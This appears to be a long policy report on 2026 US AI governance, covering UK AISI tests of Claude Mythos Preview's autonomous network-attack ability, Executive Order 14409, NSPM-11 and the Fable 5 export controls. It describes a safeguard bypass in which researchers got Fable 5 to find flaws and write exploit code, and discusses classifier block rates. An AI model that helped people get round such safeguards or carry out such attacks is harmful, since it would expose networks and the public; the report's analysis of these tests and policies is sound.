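When Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' models to justify going ahead, its policy requires it to explain its decision more fully and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from existing ones. A security agency concerned with the total risk to the country could reasonably respond to that acknowledgment by restricting the model, while Anthropic could just as reasonably release it because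 it adds little risk.

By December 2026, OpenAI was asking for shared standards so that careful companies would not lose out to less careful ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its own pause in training. It said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable rules, and that this had weakened its competitive position. Its proposal would require companies to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. OpenAI left open who would enforce this and what part governments should play.

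## April to early June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the new US orders

For its first year, the second Trump administration treated most rules on AI as obstacles in a race with China. It became somewhat more cautious after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. Over the next two months, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to share the model more widely. It also nearly abandoned an executive order on testing such models before the president signed it, and told its security agencies to adopt the best models faster.

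### What the British tests found

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Outsiders could not immediately check most of these claims, because describing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that it could later prove what it had known.

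UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. Its main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only a little more than Opus 4.6's average.

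In May the institute tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The improvement from 3 to 6 is weak evidence, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in that simulation's ordinary office systems, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

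Both simulations are easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which has no defenders or defensive tools, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the missing defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each step (an invented figure). The attacker would get past them at all 32 steps only 19% of the time, since 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. That would be a large improvement for any one company, but the same defences would protect the country as a whole much less well. A criminal who tried ten such networks would still get into at least one about 71% of the time, if the attempts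 were independent.

The tests could also understate what the model can do. The institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving as it approached that limit.

Officials also had to consider how soon other models would catch up. In November 2025 UK AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. However, the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, too few to measure the newest models well.

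Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The first point is good, because it means Mythos Preview added less danger once GPT-5.5 existed. The second is weak, because even if the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one in any two months would be over 99%.

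All these results are for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5, with modestly better cyber scores, to a small group of vetted partners. Some press accounts call both models "Mythos", so readers may mistakenly think the British institute's April results describe the model that the US government put under export controls in June.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders were 11 launch partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It said it could not release such a model generally until it had better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model.

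This kind of release can protect many more people than its members. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits. But the members have an advantage only until attackers get a comparable model, which Anthropic expected to happen before long. GPT-5.5 equalled the first version's result on "The Last Ones" within about a month. There was also some doubt about how well Anthropic could restrict the model to its chosen partners. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that in April the company was investigating possible unauthorised access.

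Anthropic later widened the programme, and in October 2026 it moved its members into a larger scheme with three levels of access for security professionals.

### What changed official minds

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models and were protecting their systems.

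*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Eleanor Mueller, Semafor, 2026) reports that the banks had warned Bessent about the systems they use to pay each other, above all the Federal Reserve's Fedwire. Fedwire carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion per working day. A day's outage would delay payments without losing the money, but a bank that isn't paid on time may be unable to make its own payments, and the private alternatives are too small to take over.

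Bank leaders had raised similar concerns for years and were already working with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve on backup methods. The possible loss was therefore already known, but the estimated chance of a successful attack rose in April. That alone could have made Bessent more worried, without making him any less willing to accept a given risk. In June he said he aimed to find the right balance between innovation and safety while keeping the lead over China, which suggests he was still weighing risks against benefits.

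Bessent also had to persuade colleagues who were on bad terms with Anthropic. In February the company had refused to drop two contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began to cut it off. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to Bessent's concerns about the financial sector and helped reopen communication with the company. Meanwhile, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was already using Mythos Preview, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

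At the end of April, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies and organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. Officials gave security as one reason. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, they also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. One source told the *Journal* that wider use of the model could hamper the government's own use of it. Anthropic denied this, telling Axios that computing power was "not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

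It is unclear from the reports which reason mattered more. Only the security reason could reflect a low tolerance for misuse, because any large customer would worry about slow service. Any effect the objection had was brief, and by early June Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

### The agreements of 5 May

CAISI had been examining models from Anthropic and OpenAI since before it got its present name. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations to that date, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

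The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so evaluators can use secret knowledge of how real attackers work. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models measures their full ability, which someone who stole a copy could use, but not how hard the released product would be to jailbreak.

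CAISI's announcement does not break the 40 evaluations down by subject or mention whether any result led a developer to delay or change a model. The purposes it lists for the agreements include information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear picture of international competition in AI. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models had the same mix of aims.

### Executive Order 14409

For a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, it seemed that the administration might take much stronger action. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The tech industry and other officials resisted, and the White House drafted a voluntary scheme instead.

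President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies and help China. A few days earlier, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

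Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, it was largely the same as the leaked draft, except that the period for government access to a new model fell from 90 days to 30. The table summarises the most relevant clauses of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

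| Clause | What it provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) to 2(c) | Agencies give priority to defending federal computer systems. They also help local bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate | 2 July |
| 2(d) | The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where agencies and willing companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs | 2 July |
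| 3(a) | Agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the NSA Director decides the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | 1 August |
| 3(b) | Agencies design a voluntary scheme for developers to have models assessed, give the government early access and help choose trusted partners | 1 August |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | None |
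| 4 | The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

Most of the order concerns the defences of the government and of organisations that could not get into Project Glasswing. This partly addresses the complaint that officials think too much about who has a model and too little about how easy networks are to break into.

The benchmark in section 3(a) measures only cyber abilities. A model could be excellent at guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen and still not be covered if its cyber abilities were mediocre. Even when a model passes the cyber threshold and the government gets early access to it, the order does not require anyone to use that access to test for biological risk.

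The NSA Director makes the decision, but must first consult several other officials, including the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Giving the NSA this role is sensible in one respect, because it probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government. But the NSA also uses software flaws to spy, so it benefits from seeing a powerful model early. That might encourage it to set the threshold low, whatever it thinks about the risk to the public.

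Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may learn its own result, but everyone else learns neither the score nor the threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. There is a case for some secrecy, because publishing detailed test problems could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a published test. Neither reason requires keeping the rules for changing the threshold secret. Even a published threshold would reveal little about the government's risk tolerance, because a model that crosses it only becomes eligible for the voluntary scheme.

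Under section 3(b), developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". For a model like Mythos Preview, the 30 days would come before the Glasswing partners got access, which is earlier than the review before public release that *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer one day. If the agencies found something alarming, they could warn the developer, but this order would not stop the developer from releasing the model.

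The shorter period leaves reviewers with fewer models to examine at once, but less time for each. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at a time if each review took 90 days, compared with two under a 30-day limit. Frazier and Rozenshtein also warn that officials who help choose the trusted partners can favor some companies over others, since a company left off the list is less prepared for new attacks. They consider these drawbacks acceptable.

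Section 3(c) limits what agencies may do under section 3 but not what they may do under other laws, so it does not guarantee that developers can release a model without permission, even though it may appear to. The clause was already in the draft that Sacks helped to stop, so it evidently did not reassure him, and his doubts were not unreasonable. Later in June the Commerce Department used export control law to require licences for two Anthropic models.

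Klare interprets the order as a turn towards caution. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it as light-touch and doubts that it will change what developers do, since five of the largest had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The order was more cautious than the administration's 2025 policy, but the CSIS view is closer to the text, which would not have stopped any release. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will have gaps if big developers decline to take part or if 30 days proves too short. The agencies completed the voluntary framework in August.

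### NSPM-11 and biological testing

Three days after the order, on 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and the intelligence agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They must change their purchasing rules within 120 days so that they can quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year. Most readers took this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

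NSPM-11 rescinded Memorandum 25, in which President Biden had divided cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear testing among the agencies. Executive Order 14409 had already provided a replacement for the cyber testing. Neither that order nor the public text of NSPM-11 mentions biology.

CAISI can still test for biological risks under Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 instructions and the AI Action Plan, and its agreements give it access to unreleased models. But a secretary's instructions and a policy plan are a weaker basis than a presidential memorandum with deadlines, and they do not clearly replace the plan for classified biological tests that Memorandum 25 called for. It is unclear who now assigns those tests, though a replacement plan may be in NSPM-11's classified annex, due by 3 September, or in another document.

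Mythos Preview's hacking ability had alarmed officials, and they responded with orders about hacking. This focus doesn't show that the government had become more tolerant of biological risk. But the case for a strict limit is stronger in biology, so the government's priorities in June 2026 reflected the latest scare more than the possible damage.

### The state as a user of AI

The US government seems to accept less risk from other people's use of AI than from its own. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes officials who feared what malicious users could do with the model while agencies were trying to get access to it. Within three days in June, the president set up a pre-release review of powerful models and ordered federal agencies to adopt such models quickly.

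Khlaaf and Myers West argued in 2025 that military AI was held to weaker standards than other dangerous technology. They compared those standards with the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use for critical systems. At the strictest level, a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 successes in a row. Even the weakest level, which allows one failure in ten, would require 29. The tests must also match the intended use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. Similarly, a model's high scores on general benchmarks do not show that it can reliably identify a military target.

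They mainly blame AI companies and AI safety organisations for the weaker standards, and their argument is only partly about governments. If they are right, the Pentagon may simply have adopted its suppliers' standards along with their products, rather than choosing a high risk tolerance itself.

NSPM-11 addresses this criticism by requiring that the AI systems agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies test them rigorously. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both take these provisions seriously in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and he welcomes the plan for security agencies to build their own means of evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change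 from Biden's policy, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

The reply is incomplete. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions, but sets no maximum failure rate. Adoption was to start at once, but the standard testing methods were not due until 3 October, and then only for review. Agencies still had some standards in the meantime, because the old rules on autonomous weapons stayed in force until the Pentagon revised them. But EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that the framework published with Memorandum 25 had banned some uses and required extra scrutiny for others, and that NSPM-11 puts nothing similar in its place.

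One of the assurance provisions could increase the risk. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This protects troops from a supplier that switches off their software during a war. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery also can't shut the system down on its own, and has to persuade the agency to act.

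All of this is consistent with the government applying a single risk tolerance. NSA analysts are much less likely than the general public to include someone who wants to rob a bank, so the probability of misuse is lower. The government also benefits directly from its own use, and counts a delay as a gain for China. The invented state in the earlier table held back a model whose release carried a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar loss. If its own use of the model carried a 0.1% chance of the same loss and brought a benefit of $5 billion (also invented), it should go ahead under the same rule, because the expected loss is only $1 billion.

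There is better evidence that officials ask for different proof when outsiders would use a model than when agencies would. In April they opposed wider access to Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, without waiting for evidence that anyone had misused it. In June the president told agencies to adopt such models before the government had settled how to test whether they were reliable enough. Yet the formal rules hardly restricted outsiders. The review in Executive Order 14409 was voluntary for developers, but agencies had to follow the instruction to adopt. Neither document states a low tolerance for other people's misuse, so any such tolerance has to be inferred from the April objection and the export controls that followed in June.

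## June 2026: the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials published little of their evidence, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic, unnamed sources and letters that reporters obtained.

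### Three days on sale

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers were set to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that someone who found a minor bypass would usually get through only to those requests and not to the dangerous abilities.

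The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and met no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another source told Reuters the government had approved the release. Both sources were on Anthropic's side of the dispute.

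Within days, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 11 June, during a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and said he was also worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

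Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Both accounts could be roughly true, since a company that has 90 minutes and has not seen the evidence will probably refuse, and a frightened official will probably take that as a lack of seriousness.

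The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central instruction: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". The requirement applied to exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

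Under American export law, a company in California that releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer there has made a "deemed export" to Canada. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but people on work visas do, and they included some of Anthropic's own staff. Online services collect customers' email addresses and payment details, but rarely their citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only way to comply immediately was to shut out everyone. A few hours earlier, officials had asked the company to take the models down, so the export rule gave them roughly what they had wanted.

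The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to makers of computer chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person.

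Lutnick relied on two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second comes from a regulation, section 744.22(b), which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

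Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave this fear of diversion some factual basis, but it found no precedent for restricting all foreign nationals because of it. One practical argument for the wider rule is that a Chinese intelligence officer, who would be unlikely to register under his own name, could use a Canadian's account, but he could also use an American's, which the letter did not restrict.

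The letter is also poor evidence of what officials feared, because Lutnick could use that power under the regulation only by describing the danger as diversion to foreign military intelligence. Bessent, whom Jassy had warned, had worried mainly about attacks on the financial system, which criminals could also carry out. If officials were mostly thinking about criminals, they could not have given that as their reason under this regulation.

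The most doubtful legal point was whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release of it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the office had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the office control remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the office could not already do so.

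The government had two possible replies. The first is that users could distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a rival model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. A distiller ends up with part of the technology, but the Lawfare essay points out that the deemed export rules exclude compiled software, even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The second reply is that the model's answers are controlled technology. The essay says this is arguable for answers that enable cyberattacks, because the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, without singling out dangerous answers.

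Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". This was the more common view among lawyers who wrote about it. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide the question.

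### What each side thought it was risking

Some officials explained their view anonymously. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. This suggests that officials were trying to gain time for that work. Lutnick gave no facts in the letter to support his finding of risk, and his department declined to comment on it. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. If that is true, the fear of diversion had some basis, but the government did not make the case publicly.

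Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that what it revealed was not dangerous. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that these flaws were minor, relatively simple and already known. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same material. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of the flaws. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

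Anthropic ran those tests itself, so an outside opinion is useful. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask, and the model had answered as it should. Her assessment is good evidence about what Amazon found, but weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could have found by building on the same technique.

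Customers risked losing the product. Legion makes software that drafts court documents, and some of its developers work from Canada. In its complaint, quoted by TechSpot, it said, "The harm to Legion is immediate, irreparable, and existential." Its basic objection is reasonable, because it had done nothing wrong and had no chance to argue its case, although it had an obvious reason to describe its losses strongly and could still use other Anthropic models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that advises government contractors, notes that nobody notified or consulted business customers before the controls were imposed or lifted. Ordinary contracts, which compensate customers for short outages and let them leave after long ones, are also poorly suited to an 18-day shutdown. The firm advises companies to arrange a backup model.

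Customers who follow this advice are managing the risk that a supplier fails or a government intervenes. They give little weight to the risk of attacks on other people, and many Fable users had already complained that its safeguards blocked too much.

Some of the objections came from security professionals, who use the models but also have to think about attackers. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By 16 June it had more than 125 signatories, according to Fortune (2026), including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". According to SecurityWeek, they also asked for an open, scientific process for assessing such risks in future. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts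 in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies, so not all the signatories opposed government control as such.

Defenders abroad lost more than American defenders did. The order shut out security teams in allied countries because of their nationality, and when Mythos 5 partly returned, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that only American organisations got it. Software flaws in one country can easily cause harm in another. An unrepaired system in Germany, for example, can expose the American companies that depend on it.

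The defenders' argument that the bypass was harmless weakens part of their claim that losing the models hurt them. If other models could do everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, defenders could use those models instead, so losing Fable would have had little effect on that work. Fable also blocked most of the advanced security tasks they would have wanted. Their main loss must have come from what Mythos 5 could do better than its rivals, and only the vetted partners had Mythos 5. The signatories had a stronger case about Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and which Amazon's bypass did not involve.

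| | US government | Anthropic | Customers and defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss it feared | Adversaries gain Mythos-level hacking ability | A standard that no released model could meet | A working tool disappears and repairs slow down |
| Evidence it gave | Amazon's report, which officials at first described to Anthropic only verbally | Its own tests of other models on the same flaws | Their experience of defensive work, and lost business |
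| What it compared the models with | Weaker models already on sale | What other models could do with the same flaws | Attackers who keep their own tools |

### Tolerance, probability or baseline

Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5 with what existing models could do, and found nothing new. Officials looked at the model behind the safeguards, which was better at hacking than anything else on sale, and treated the bypass as a sign that the safeguards might not hold. Anthropic's comparison shows how much harm the reported technique could do, but not how likely it was that somebody would soon find a worse one.

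That probability depends on how surprising a narrow bypass is. Suppose an official had thought there was a 5% chance that attackers would find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 within the year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Suppose also that when safeguards are weak enough for a universal jailbreak, somebody reports a narrow one in the first week 90% of the time. If strong safeguards produce such a report 80% of the time, the news from Amazon should barely have changed the official's mind:

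0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 5.6%

If strong safeguards produce one only 10% of the time, the answer is very different:

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

Suppose a universal jailbreak would create a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar attack. The added probability of the attack is then about 0.06% in the first case and 0.32% in the second. The hypothetical state in the earlier table breaks even at 0.2%, so it would leave Fable 5 on sale in the first case and hold it back in the second, even though its risk tolerance and estimate of the harm are the same in both.

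The first case is probably closer to the truth. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and many AI security experts say all current models have them. An official could fairly object that Amazon got around the safeguards within days, even though the government's own testers had helped examine them before release. But Amazon's speed was not very surprising if the testers had already assumed that narrow jailbreaks existed.

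Evidence of an unusually low tolerance for risk is harder to find. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Taken literally, this is a tolerance of zero, and Anthropic was right that applying it to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments." But the government left weaker models with similar flaws on sale, and at the end of June it accepted a safeguard for Fable 5 that still failed occasionally. An agency that is stricter with a more capable model may expect more harm from it, rather than tolerate less risk.

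*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out a defence of the order that does not depend on any estimate of the risk, which is that officials should stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. A short ban gives up less of the model's benefit than a long one, but it also prevents less of the danger. Eighteen days is about 5% of a year, so if the danger and the benefit are both spread evenly over the year, the ban removes about 5% of each, and the trade-off is no better than that of a year-long ban. A temporary ban offers a better trade-off only if the danger is concentrated in those days or if officials learn something during them.

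Both conditions plausibly held on 12 June, because Anthropic had not yet blocked a known bypass and officials had not had time to study it. But the argument doesn't justify the 90-minute deadline or the decision to cover Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners and mostly lacked the safeguards that Amazon's bypass worked on.

The dispute therefore seems to have been mainly about how likely harm was and what to compare the models with. A low tolerance for risk may have contributed, but an official with an ordinary tolerance could have made the same decision after reading too much into Amazon's report.

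### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives, led by Sam Liccardo of California, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In several of them, the members asked for the evidence that would separate these explanations. They requested the factual basis for the finding about military intelligence and the technical evaluations behind it. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked when Anthropic was first told about the concern and whether it had a chance to fix the problem.

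One question concerned procedure. The section of the Export Control Reform Act that Lutnick used also describes a process in which agencies consult one another and notify the public before they identify a technology as one to control. The members asked whether the department had followed it, and if not, what allowed it to skip it. (An emergency might be a good reason, but the department would still have to say so.)

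They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide, and requested a reply by 26 June. That day, Lutnick told Anthropic that some organisations could have Mythos 5 back. His letters to the company give only partial answers to the members' questions. The letters list promises Anthropic had made, but contain no test that another developer could use to tell whether its own model was at risk.

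### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting officials in Washington soon after the shutdown. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks". Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

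The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who had access, because they could check a list of companies but not the general public. It fits the stated worry about diversion better than the worry about Amazon's bypass.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The change also makes Fable 5 flag harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and some users had already found the earlier safeguards too strict.

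As with GPT-6 Astra's refusals, somebody who kept trying could still get past the new classifier, even with a 99% block rate, though Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. More importantly, the 99% figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a different one.

Anthropic also reported that researchers from CAISI had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the company had an incentive to put it favourably. If it is accurate, the safeguards in place on 12 June were already strong, and the main change over those 18 days was in what officials knew. That would support the case for pausing to investigate, but it would also mean that the investigation found less danger than officials had feared.

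According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities important to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It said it would share serious jailbreaks quickly, give officials its reports on attackers before publication, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

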